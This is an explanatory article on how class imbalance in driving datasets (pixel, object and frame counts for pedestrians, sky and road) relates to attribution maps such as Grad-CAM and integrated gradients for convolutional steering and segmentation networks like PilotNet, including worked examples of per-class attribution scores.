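# Dataset imbalance and attribution bias in convolutional driving models

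## What is a convolutional driving model, and what does it mean to say what it attends to?

A convolutional driving model is a neural network that processes camera images of the road by convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across the image. Some of these networks steer a car, while others only label the scene and separate software does the driving. Engineers train both kinds on recordings of ordinary driving, in which road, sky and vehicles fill far more of the image than pedestrians do. Each of these categories is an object class, and class imbalance means that the classes appear in very unequal amounts, whether one counts pixels, objects or frames.

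A network trained on such images may come to depend on the common classes at the expense of the rare ones. Researchers investigate this with attribution maps, which are heatmaps that score each image location by its contribution to the network's output. An attribution bias is a systematic gap between the attribution a class receives and its importance for the driving task. To establish such a bias, researchers need to know what output the training rewarded and how the heatmap was calculated, because a blank area over a pedestrian is not enough evidence by itself.

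### Networks that drive and networks that label

The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes the usual self-driving system as a combination of many models that detect signs, cars and pedestrians, segment lanes, estimate motion and track other road users. Detection and segmentation networks are perception models, which label what is in the image but do not drive. A segmentation network outputs a segmentation map, which gives the object class of every pixel in the image. An end-to-end driving model replaces this combination with a single network that maps camera images directly to a driving command, such as a steering angle, or to a planned path.

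PilotNet, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, is the standard example of an end-to-end driving model. Its ancestor ALVINN steered a vehicle with a tiny network in 1989. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) presented PilotNet as DAVE-2, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) used the present name. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that outputs lane boundaries and a trajectory, which a separate controller follows. The 2016–2017 version is simpler to reason about because it outputs a single number.

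### From pixels to feature maps

A colour image is three grids of numbers. A convolution takes a small grid of weights, called the kernel, lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this calculation patch by patch until the kernel has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. A kernel with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives large values wherever the image passes from dark to bright, so its feature map marks vertical edges. Later layers apply new kernels to the feature maps of earlier ones. Between layers, the network applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero.

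As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains, the size of a feature map is the number of places where the kernel fits. For an input $n$ pixels wide, a kernel $k$ wide and a step (the stride) of $s$ pixels, that number is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 .$$

With a stride of 1, the maps shrink slowly. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200. A stride of 2 roughly halves the map's height and width at each layer.

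PilotNet takes an image 200 pixels wide and 66 high, as MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab* sets out in a teaching version of the code. A fixed layer first normalises the pixel values. Applying the formula to the kernels and strides in the 2016 paper gives these sizes:

| Layer | Kernel and stride | Feature maps | Height × width of each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 3 colour planes | 66 × 200 |
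| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 24 | 31 × 98 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 36 | 14 × 47 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 48 | 5 × 22 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 | 3 × 20 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 | 1 × 18 |
| Fully connected layers | | 100, 50 and 10 units | |
| Output | | 1 number | |

The last convolutional layer therefore outputs 64 × 18 = 1,152 values. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues, 2018) lists the same figure for a near-copy of PilotNet at the car-parts supplier Valeo. The network has about 252,000 weights, which agrees with the 250,000 parameters that NVIDIA reported.

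The shape of the final feature maps and the cropping of the input both matter for any study of object classes. The final maps are one row high, and each of their 18 positions draws on a patch of the input 61 pixels square, nearly the full height of the image. The maps therefore preserve horizontal position but almost no vertical position. In the simulator screenshot that Bojarski and colleagues print, the rectangle sent to the network lies below the horizon. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), which describes a similar network, reports cropping images partly to remove "an excessive amount of sky". A class can thus have a large pixel share (the fraction of an image's pixels that belong to it) in the raw recordings but a share near zero in the cropped input, and only the share in the cropped input can affect what the network relies on.

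### What the training signal contains

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. PilotNet's target is $y = 1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres that the human driver chose. Left turns are negative, right turns positive, and straight driving is zero. (With $r$ itself, straight driving would be infinite.) Over $N$ training frames the loss is the mean squared error between the target and the network's output $\hat{y}$:

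$$L_{\text{steer}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_n - y_n)^2 .$$

The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes with respect to each weight. The training program computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, a procedure called backpropagation. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

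That formula contains no object classes. PilotNet's training data consist of frames paired with steering commands, with no labels for which pixels show a pedestrian and which show sky. Both appear in the input, but those categories come from the people who study the network.

A segmentation network is different. Its usual loss averages over the $P$ labelled pixels of an image:

$$L_{\text{seg}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \log q_p(c_p),$$

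where $c_p$ is the true class of pixel $p$ and $q_p(c_p)$ is the probability that the network assigns to it. If pedestrians cover one pixel in 200, they supply one term in 200. Class imbalance enters this loss by plain arithmetic, and an engineer can counter it by giving the pedestrian terms more weight. The steering loss has no pedestrian terms to reweight. Khan, Schön and Wenzel (2019), in *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, worked with both kinds of network in the CARLA driving simulator. Their perception module learned from maps of 13 object classes, and when they merged some classes they had to train a new one. Their end-to-end steering network, trained on camera images, had no class list to change.

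One way the make-up of the data could affect a steering network is through co-occurrence, meaning how often a class appears together with a particular target output. Training encourages the network to use a pedestrian's pixels when the driver swerves, but not when the pedestrian stands on the pavement and the driver carries straight on, because the target is then the same as if the pavement were empty. On this account, the pedestrian class's influence depends on the number of times a pedestrian's presence coincided with a change in steering. A class could fill half of every image without ever predicting anything. Area might still matter indirectly, since a large region touches more kernel positions and so has more chances to shape the weights, but the loss formula alone does not determine how much.

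The choice of frames and outputs also makes pedestrians less relevant to what a steering network learns. Bojarski and colleagues kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. Toromanoff and colleagues dropped very slow driving to exclude car parks and crowded urban areas, where many of the pedestrians would probably be. Drivers also tend to brake for people more than they steer around them, and Bojarski and colleagues (2020) report that adaptive cruise control handled speed in NVIDIA's first road car. A steering network with low attribution on pedestrians may therefore be performing its task correctly, even if the task was poorly chosen.

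A steering loss directly reflects one imbalance, the uneven distribution of steering angles. In Valeo's recordings, more than 90% of steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and a network trained on all the data was biased towards going straight. NVIDIA's team addressed the same bias by including a higher proportion of frames from curves.

Bojarski and colleagues printed the first two layers' feature maps for two images to try to show that useful features can form without class labels. For an unpaved road, the maps traced the road's outline; for a forest, they contained mostly noise. Two images chosen by the network's makers illustrate the claim more than they test it, and an outline in a feature map does not prove that the steering output depends on that outline. Attribution methods try to identify what the output does depend on.

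### Grad-CAM for a classifier

Grad-CAM is the most widely known of these methods for convolutional networks. It weights a layer's feature maps by the gradient of the output with respect to them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) on image classifiers and on networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them, none of them for driving.

A trained classifier gives each class $c$, such as "dog", a score $y^c$. In a chosen convolutional layer, normally the last, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of the $k$-th feature map at row $i$ and column $j$. The network's weights are now fixed, and the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score would change if that one value changed. Near the current image, the score is roughly a constant plus a sum of contributions, each a feature-map value multiplied by its gradient.

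Grad-CAM simplifies this sum by giving each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients over all $Z$ positions:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

A map with a large positive $\alpha^c_k$ is one whose activity raises the dog score. Adding up the maps with these weights gives a total for each position, and a ReLU then removes the negative totals:

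$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The heatmap is this grid stretched to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative locations probably belong to other categories in the picture. If a cat sits beside the dog, the cat's pixels may lower the dog score, and including them would clutter a map of the evidence for "dog". The cat has its own score, so anyone can draw a second map for it.

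A Grad-CAM heatmap has the resolution of the layer it is computed from, which was 14 × 14 for the classifiers in the original paper. PilotNet's last convolutional layer gives a single row of 18 values, so a heatmap made there cannot show whether a highlighted area is sky or the road beneath it. An analyst can use the third layer instead, which has 5 × 22 maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM separates classes less well in shallower layers.

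### Grad-CAM for a steering angle

The formula accepts any differentiable output, so one may put the steering output $\hat{y}$ in place of $y^c$. The weights become averages of $\partial \hat{y} / \partial A^k_{ij}$, and the total at each position is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} .$$

In PilotNet's convention, a positive $M_{ij}$ pushes the output to the right and a negative one pushes it to the left. The final ReLU keeps the positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. In a classifier, this step removes evidence for other classes. In PilotNet, it removes the evidence for steering left, which can't be recovered from another output because there is only one. If NVIDIA's engineers had chosen the opposite sign convention, the same network and image would have produced a heatmap showing only the evidence for steering left.

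An invented example shows how much this can matter. A parked car on the left contributes +0.6, which pushes the output to the right. A kerb on the right contributes −0.8, which pushes it to the left, and a lane line adds +0.1. The sum is −0.1, a slight turn to the left. The last column gives the car's attribution share, the fraction of the heatmap's total score that falls on the car.

| Treatment of the sign | Car | Kerb | Lane line | Car's attribution share |
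|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Gradient negated, then ReLU | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Absolute value | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 40% |

In the notebook *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, a steering network outputs −0.93, a hard left. The software's default map shows the regions that raise the output, which are those that steer the car right, so it omits the kerb, which determined the turn. The toolkit's documentation, *What is Saliency?*, warns of this problem and offers settings to show regions that lower or maintain the output.

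One fix is to negate the gradients, which gives a map of the evidence for the other direction. Selvaraju and colleagues had already proposed this for classifiers, to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident. The code in a post on *A Computer Vision and Machine learning blog* flips the sign according to the predicted angle, so the map always shows the evidence for the turn the network made and hides the evidence against it. For nearly straight driving, the post treats a very small gradient as support for not steering, which is doubtful because a region with no influence also has a small gradient. Outside driving, *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses* (2022) replaced the ReLU with an absolute value when its network predicted a quantity, which keeps the evidence for both directions but no longer distinguishes them. For comparing object classes, it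 is probably best to keep the signed totals and report left and right separately, and to use the absolute value only when a study needs one number per class. Khan and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their small steering network and noted that the task was regression, but they do not say how they handled negative values.

Grad-CAM's averaging step causes a second problem, which changing the final ReLU does not fix. Using one weight per feature map is a tolerable shortcut for a classifier, because a dog is a dog wherever it appears in the image, but steering depends on position. For example, activity in a feature map for lane edges might raise the output by 0.5 per unit on the left half and lower it by 0.5 per unit on the right half. The average gradient is then zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map no weight even though the network uses it on both sides. Multiplying gradient and activation at each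 position before summing the maps avoids this cancellation, but the result is no longer strictly Grad-CAM.

Two studies that both report Grad-CAM results may have used different formulas. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) points out that some implementations called "Grad-CAM" delete negative gradients before averaging them. With a steering output, this deletion discards leftward evidence one step earlier.

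### VisualBackProp and integrated gradients

*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016), from NVIDIA's own team, describes a method that doesn't use gradients. It averages all the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two point by point, and repeats until the resulting mask reaches the size of the input image. This combines the relevance found in deep layers with the detail in shallow ones. On steering networks trained with the public Udacity driving data, a mask took 2.0 milliseconds, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that redistributes the output backwards through the network. However, the calculation leaves out the fully connected layers that turn features into a steering angle, so the mask doesn't distinguish features that steer the car left from those that steer it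 right, or features that those layers use from ones they ignore. The same group later supported the method with a test that shifted the highlighted pixels sideways and measured the change in steering.

Integrated gradients assigns a signed score to every input value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and add up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

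$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The scores sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For a steering network, they therefore divide up the difference between the angle for the real image and the angle for the baseline, and their signs show which direction each pixel pushes the steering. A black baseline image usually gives a classifier score near zero, which can be read as "no evidence", but in a steering network zero means straight ahead. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ also gives any black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, so the scores can miss the influence of a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the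 method is unique, and offers four new sets of axioms that do single it out.

### Two meanings of attention

Papers on all these methods often say that a network "looks at" or "attends to" a lane line, a figure of speech meaning that the lane line received a high attribution score. But "attention" is also the name of a network component. An attention layer computes weights while the network is running and multiplies features by them, so the weights help to produce the output. An analyst produces an attribution map afterwards, and the map does not affect how the car drives.

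The steering network of Kim (2017) has attention in the second sense because its heatmap is part of the control calculation. Kim still tested which highlighted regions had a causal effect on the output. This was sensible because a region can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the output. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2021) mixes the two senses. Its network contains attention layers, but the paper calls the heatmaps from Grad-CAM "attention maps".

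The distinction has become more important with the transformer, a type of network built mainly from attention layers. The leading driving systems of 2025 and 2026 are largely transformer-based, as far as their makers disclose the design, though some keep a convolutional network as the first stage. Researchers still study purely convolutional models for practical reasons. A controlled test of class imbalance requires retraining a network many times on altered data, which takes little compute when the network has a quarter of a million weights. Convolutional feature maps also keep the layout of the image, so researchers can lay a heatmap over a segmentation map without much guesswork.

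## How unequally are object classes represented in driving datasets?

Whether pedestrians are a rare class in a driving dataset depends on what one counts. Counting pixels gives a class's pixel share. Counting objects treats six people at a bus stop as six, however far away they are. Counting frames gives a frame share, the fraction of images in which the class appears at all. When all frames are the same size, pixel share and frame share are connected:

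$$\text{pixel share} = \text{frame share} \times \text{average area in the frames that contain the class}.$$

A low pixel share can therefore mean that a class seldom appears, or that it appears often and is small each time.

### Frames against pixels

Franchi, Hariat and colleagues (2023) report both counts in *InfraParis* for 7,301 images of Paris and its suburbs that they labelled for training perception models. The frame shares below are their image counts divided by 7,301.

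| Class | Images containing it | Frame share | Pixel share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7,292 | 99.9% | 0.77% |
| Sky | 7,260 | 99.4% | 10.10% |
| Building | 6,917 | 94.7% | 12.69% |
| Car | 6,906 | 94.6% | 3.42% |
| Person | 3,755 | 51.4% | 0.16% |
| Bus | 686 | 9.4% | 0.13% |

Sky appears in about twice as many frames as people but has 63 times as many pixels. People cover about 0.3% of the image on average in frames that contain them. The classes also rank differently by frame count than by pixel count. Poles appear in more frames than buildings but have a sixteenth as many pixels. Buses appear in less than a fifth as many frames as people but have almost as many pixels.

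These figures may not be reliable, because the same table lists road in 7,326 images, more than the dataset contains. It also lists riders in 7,174 images but gives them only 0.03% of the pixels, which is probably a mistake. Annotators left about 41% of all pixels unlabelled, so sky's share of the labelled pixels is nearer a sixth than a tenth.

### Counting objects

Pedestrians look much less rare in a count of objects. Such a count leaves out sky and road because they do not divide into separate things, and *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) numbers individual objects only for classes that can be separated this way. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues) counts people and vehicles in 3,475 finely labelled images, mostly from German cities. The totals for the other datasets in the table below come from *Attribute Annotation and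 Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023). KITTI is an older German dataset, and nuImages is the set of labelled single images that accompanies nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore.

| Dataset | People | Vehicles | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 24,400 | 41,000 | 1.7 |
| nuImages | 165,587 | 332,637 | 2.0 |
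| KITTI | 6,336 | 33,261 | 5.2 |
| BDD100K | 109,777 | 875,024 | 8.0 |

These ratios are approximate because Cityscapes counts bicycles as vehicles and the BDD100K total excludes them, but all are far below the 63 to 1 ratio of sky to people in InfraParis.

Pedestrians outnumber some kinds of vehicle. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) lists 135,870 pedestrians, 202,947 cars and 6,741 buses in the nuImages training set, or about 20 pedestrians for every bus. *Semantic Information for Object Detection* (2023) reports that people make up 33.1% of the objects in a partial Cityscapes training set and cars make up 52.6%. Riders, meaning people on bicycles or motorcycles, make up only 2.9%.

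In video datasets, the same person gets a new box in every labelled frame, so the number of boxes overstates how much variety the data contain. The tracking part of BDD100K has 440,000 boxes around people but only 24,000 individuals, or about 18 boxes per person. Eighteen views of one pedestrian are less useful for training a network than single views of 18 different people. Cars outnumber people by about six to one in boxes and by four to one as individuals.

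The number of cameras also affects object counts. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports averages of 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles per keyframe, a fully labelled moment in the recording. Each keyframe combines images from six cameras facing in all directions, so the average is a little over one pedestrian per image, compared with 7.0 people per image in Cityscapes.

### Counting pixels

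The widest published gap comes from DS20k, a private Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 labelled frames. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, used it to train a perception model. They counted about $1.3 \times 10^7$ pixels of people and $1.5 \times 10^9$ of drivable surface:

$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^9}{1.3 \times 10^7} \approx 115 .$$

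If the pixel counts are from images at the 640 × 480 resolution used for training, people cover about 0.2% of the pixels and drivable surface about 25%. The average frame would then contain about 650 pixels of people, or a square about 26 pixels wide.

*Streetview Semantics*, a student project, reports that road makes up 26.43% of the pixels in BDD100K, sky 20.85%, cars 10.65% and people 0.35%. The counts in its table add up to only about 53 million pixels, equal to around 60 images at full resolution or 400 at the reduced size the students first trained on. The table therefore can't cover the 10,000 images they worked with. The shares are still plausible, and the ratio of sky to people, 59 to 1, is close to the one from Paris.

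Cordts and colleagues published the Cityscapes pixel counts as charts. In the chart of broad class categories, the main axis runs to 40%, while the human category has a separate panel with an axis marked only to 2%. Wang and Pan (2018) state in *DSNet for Real-Time Driving Scene Semantic Segmentation* that road and sky appear in every Cityscapes image, but give no count.

### Why the counts are so uneven

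Perspective explains much of the gap in pixel counts between classes. A camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels shows an object $H$ metres tall and $Z$ metres away at a height of $fH/Z$ pixels. Width shrinks in the same proportion, so area falls with the square of the distance. The front camera in nuScenes produces 1,600 by 900 pixel images with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, which makes $f$ about 1,140. A person approximated as a rectangle 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide fills about 11,000 pixels at 10 metres, or 0.8% of the image, and about 700 pixels at 40 metres, or 0.05%. Sky and road usually fill far more of the image, because sky does not shrink with distance and the visible road starts just beyond the bonnet.

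Class frequencies also depend on the camera's position and the shape of its view. Cordts and colleagues attribute the abundance of sky in CamVid, an older dataset from Cambridge, to cameras with a taller field of view. Classes also tend to appear in particular parts of the image. The survey *Deep Semantic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, by Siam, Elkerdawy and colleagues (2017), notes that the road lies mostly in the bottom half. Chan and colleagues calculated how often people appeared at each pixel position in DS20k and found none in the upper part of the image. They expected their network to be biased against predicting a person there, which could cause errors where a street runs uphill.

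Recording location strongly affects the number of pedestrians in a dataset but has much less effect on the number of sky pixels. BDD100K has 1.2 people per training image, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the highways and other non-city scenes in BDD100K. *SydneyScapes* (2025), an Australian dataset, has daytime, night and people subsets. Road, building and sky are common in all three, while people and cars are especially prominent in the night and people subsets, which come from urban and residential streets.

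The choice of frames matters as much as the choice of route. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues hand-picked 5,000 finely labelled images for variety, including in foreground objects, and did not record in heavy rain or snow. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues chose 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each, including some with jaywalkers. Yu and colleagues took the frame at the tenth second of each clip uploaded by drivers. Pedestrians are therefore probably rarer in an ordinary driving log than in Cityscapes and nuScenes.

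Some of the imbalance comes from the instructions to annotators. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest, compared with 36 times in KITTI. Caesar and colleagues attribute this to their fine-grained list of 23 classes, so merging classes would reduce the ratio without changing the images. The Cityscapes benchmark reduces its imbalance by leaving out the rarest classes, and keeps 19 of the 30 that annotators labelled. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if it had at least one lidar or radar point, so the count may omit distant pedestrians who appear only in the camera images. Annotators spent under seven minutes on each of Cityscapes' 20,000 coarsely labelled images, compared with more than an hour and a half on each finely labelled one. The coarse labels cover 67.5% of the pixels, compared with 97.1% for the fine labels, and omit areas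 near the edges of objects. This probably affects pedestrians more than sky, because more of a small figure's area lies near its edges.

### Differences within the pedestrian class

A dataset can contain many pedestrians but very few from some groups. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled the age, sex, skin tone and means of transport of more than 90,000 people in six datasets, including KITTI, BDD100K and nuImages. They describe children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility vehicles as "extremely underrepresented". They also summarise an earlier study of roughly 5,500 pedestrians in BDD100K, which found more than three times as many people with light skin as with dark skin. Annotators can judge such attributes only when a person appears large enough in the image, so the findings describe nearby pedestrians better than distant ones.

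Class definitions can remove a group from the pedestrian count. InfraParis defines a person in a wheelchair as a "rider", together with cyclists, skateboarders and people on horses. Measuring a network's attribution on the dataset's "person" class therefore gives no information about wheelchair users.

### The imbalance of steering commands

All these counts come from labels for perception models. An end-to-end driving model could train on some of the same recordings, since Caesar and colleagues publish the car's steering angles and Yu and colleagues its trajectory. The model's training targets would be imbalanced in the same way as Valeo's recordings, in which fewer than one steering-wheel angle in ten was more than 10 degrees from straight ahead. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by 10 degrees turns the front tyres by less than one degree, so the other frames recorded a slight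 correction at most.

Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2016) faced the same problem in *Find Your Own Way* with a network that marks the drivable path in an image. It is a perception model, but its labels came from the route the human driver took. They note that a random sample of their recordings would have contained mostly straight driving, so they grouped frames by how fast the car was turning and sampled across the groups.

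In the data used to train a steering network, an object affects the steering command in far fewer frames than it appears in. Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 frames and that pedestrians appear in half of them, as in InfraParis. If one frame in ten has a large steering angle and turning is unrelated to the presence of pedestrians, about 5,000 frames contain both. Most of those show a bend or a junction where somebody happened to be standing. If drivers steer around a pedestrian in one of every 200 frames that contain one, pedestrians affect the steering in only 250 frames. From the other turning frames, the network could learn a coincidental association, such as one between people on a street corner and turning.

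The figure of one in 200 is invented. The class totals for Cityscapes, BDD100K and nuScenes count the objects in view but don't show how the driver responded to them. Researchers could estimate the true figure from nuScenes, which has both object labels and steering angles, but they would have to decide which object caused each steering change.

### What is left after preprocessing

Published class counts describe whole images, but a driving network often receives only part of one. Barnes and colleagues removed the sky and the car's bonnet before training, and the PilotNet input that NVIDIA's team illustrated lay below the horizon. Removing all the sky from the BDD100K sample would eliminate the most obvious imbalance in the raw recordings. It would raise the road's share from 26% to 33% and people's share from 0.35% to 0.44%, leaving the ratio of road to people at 75 to 1.

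Cropping an image at the horizon also removes parts of objects along with the sky. On flat ground, the horizon crosses every object at the height of the camera. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the crop cuts off the top 0.3 metres of a person 1.7 metres tall, at any distance, and removes most traffic lights. Anyone comparing a heatmap with class counts should therefore recount the classes on the cropped segmentation maps.

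Shrinking the image leaves the shares roughly unchanged but leaves each object with fewer pixels. PilotNet's input is 200 pixels wide, an eighth of the width of a nuScenes image. At that scale, the person 40 metres away is about 2 pixels wide and 6 high, narrower than the network's first 5 × 5 kernel. Cordts and colleagues measured a related effect on the Cityscapes segmentation maps, without using a network. Halving the resolution hardly changed the standard overlap score, which large objects dominate, but clearly lowered a version that gives small objects more weight.

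## How does a segmentation map turn a heatmap into a score for each class?

A heatmap of a street scene shows where the scores are high but doesn't identify the class of each pixel, which a ground-truth segmentation map supplies. An analyst can overlay the two, add up the heatmap separately for road, sky, vehicles and pedestrians, and compare each total with the area of the class. *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model* (Chalom, 2024) did this for steering networks with a scheme called GradSUM. The arithmetic is easy, but some choices in the method can change a class's score severalfold.

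### From heatmap to class totals

The analyst runs the network on a frame and computes an attribution map for its output. The scores must not be negative, because later steps treat them as portions of a total. In the earlier example of the parked car, kerb and lane line, the signed scores sum to −0.1, so the car's 0.6 would be a "share" of −600%. The analyst can avoid this by taking absolute values or by making separate maps for left and right.

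Integrated gradients also produces three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the analyst has to combine them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways and reported whichever gave each attribution method its best result. That is fair when comparing methods at their best, but anyone measuring bias should choose one way before seeing the class scores.

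The next step is to enlarge the heatmap to the size of the image. For Grad-CAM, Arras and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Resizing the segmentation map instead requires copying the nearest label, because averages of class numbers are meaningless. If road is class 1 and sky is class 3, their average is class 2, which might be pedestrian.

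The heatmap and segmentation map must also cover the same part of the scene. In *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance*, the steering network receives images with the top 35% and bottom 15% cropped off, which leaves half the frame. A class that lies entirely within this half takes up twice the share of pixels in the cropped image as in the full frame. If the pixel shares came from the uncropped segmentation map, a uniform heatmap would appear to favour that class by a factor of two.

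The analyst can now add up the scores. Let $a_p$ be the score at pixel $p$ and $c_p$ the class of that pixel, and let $N_c$ of the image's $N$ pixels belong to class $c$. The attribution share $A_c$, the pixel share $S_c$ and the relative attribution $R_c$ are

$$A_c = \frac{\sum_{p:\,c_p=c} a_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p}, \qquad S_c = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad R_c = \frac{A_c}{S_c}.$$

Relative attribution is the average score of a pixel in the class divided by the average score of a pixel in the whole image. A value of 1 means that the class's share of the attribution equals its share of the pixels. The average of all classes' values, weighted by pixel share, is always 1, so one class can rise only if another falls. The highest possible value is $1/S_c$, where $S_c$ is the class's share of the pixels, so the value can vary much more for small classes than for large ones. The maximum is 4 for a class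 that covers 25% of the image and 200 for one that covers 0.5%.

The formula fails if the heatmap is zero everywhere. Arras and colleagues got such Grad-CAM maps for some inputs and discarded them. Doing the same with a steering network could distort the results, because in PilotNet's sign convention, Grad-CAM's standard ReLU sets the whole map to zero whenever every location pushes the output to the left. The discarded frames would therefore mostly be left turns.

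### A worked example

The shares below are invented, but the pixel shares are of the same order as the published counts for whole images.

| Class | Pixel share | Attribution share | Relative attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 35% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Sky | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Buildings and vegetation | 31.5% | 23% | 0.7 |
| Vehicles | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Pedestrians | 0.5% | 1% | 2.0 |

The average pedestrian pixel scores about 3.3 times as high as the average sky pixel (2.0 / 0.6). Sky still gets 15 times the total attribution of pedestrians because it has 50 times as many pixels, so the attribution shares alone could make it look as if the network neglects people.

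Attribution share is how much of the heatmap's total lies on a class, while relative attribution compares the scores of the class's pixels with that of the average pixel. Comparing one pedestrian with one car requires a third number, the attribution per object. If the frame contains two pedestrians and four vehicles, each pedestrian gets 0.5% of the attribution and each vehicle gets 4%, even though both classes have a relative attribution of 2.0.

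Whether 1% is enough depends on how much the pedestrians matter for the steering in that frame. The analyst can't determine this from these numbers and has to establish it without the heatmap.

The ratio of 3.3 also depends on how the analyst combined the colour channels. Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, used a rule that squares the scores. If all pixels within a class had equal scores, squaring would raise the ratio between pedestrian and sky pixels from 3.3 to 11 for the same network.

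### Mass, rank and pointing

Researchers outside driving developed several similar scores to test attribution methods. Arras and colleagues proposed relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. Their network answered questions about rendered pictures of coloured shapes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask $G$ marked the pixels of the sphere. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of the heatmap's total inside the mask:

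$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} a_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p}.$$

If $G$ contains all the pixels of one object class, this is the same as attribution share. The word "accuracy" suits the original test because the question determines which object matters and the plain grey background contains no information. In a road scene, we don't know in advance which pixels should matter. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM to a perception model trained on Cityscapes. In one of their images, the heatmap for "sky" was strongest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may help the network recognise sky, in which case the low score on sky itself is not a mistake.

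Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the mask has $K$ pixels, the analyst takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the image and calculates the fraction of them inside the mask:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The number of pixels that rank accuracy uses therefore depends on the class. PilotNet's input has 13,200 pixels. With the shares in the worked example, rank accuracy would use the top 3,300 pixels for sky and the top 66 for pedestrians. A random heatmap would score about 25% for sky and 0.5% for pedestrians, so raw scores are not comparable between classes.

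A fixed cut-off, such as the top 5% of pixels for every class, makes the classes' scores comparable. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) defined a score of this kind in *Global Saliency* to measure how much skin-lesion classifiers relied on ink marks around the lesions.

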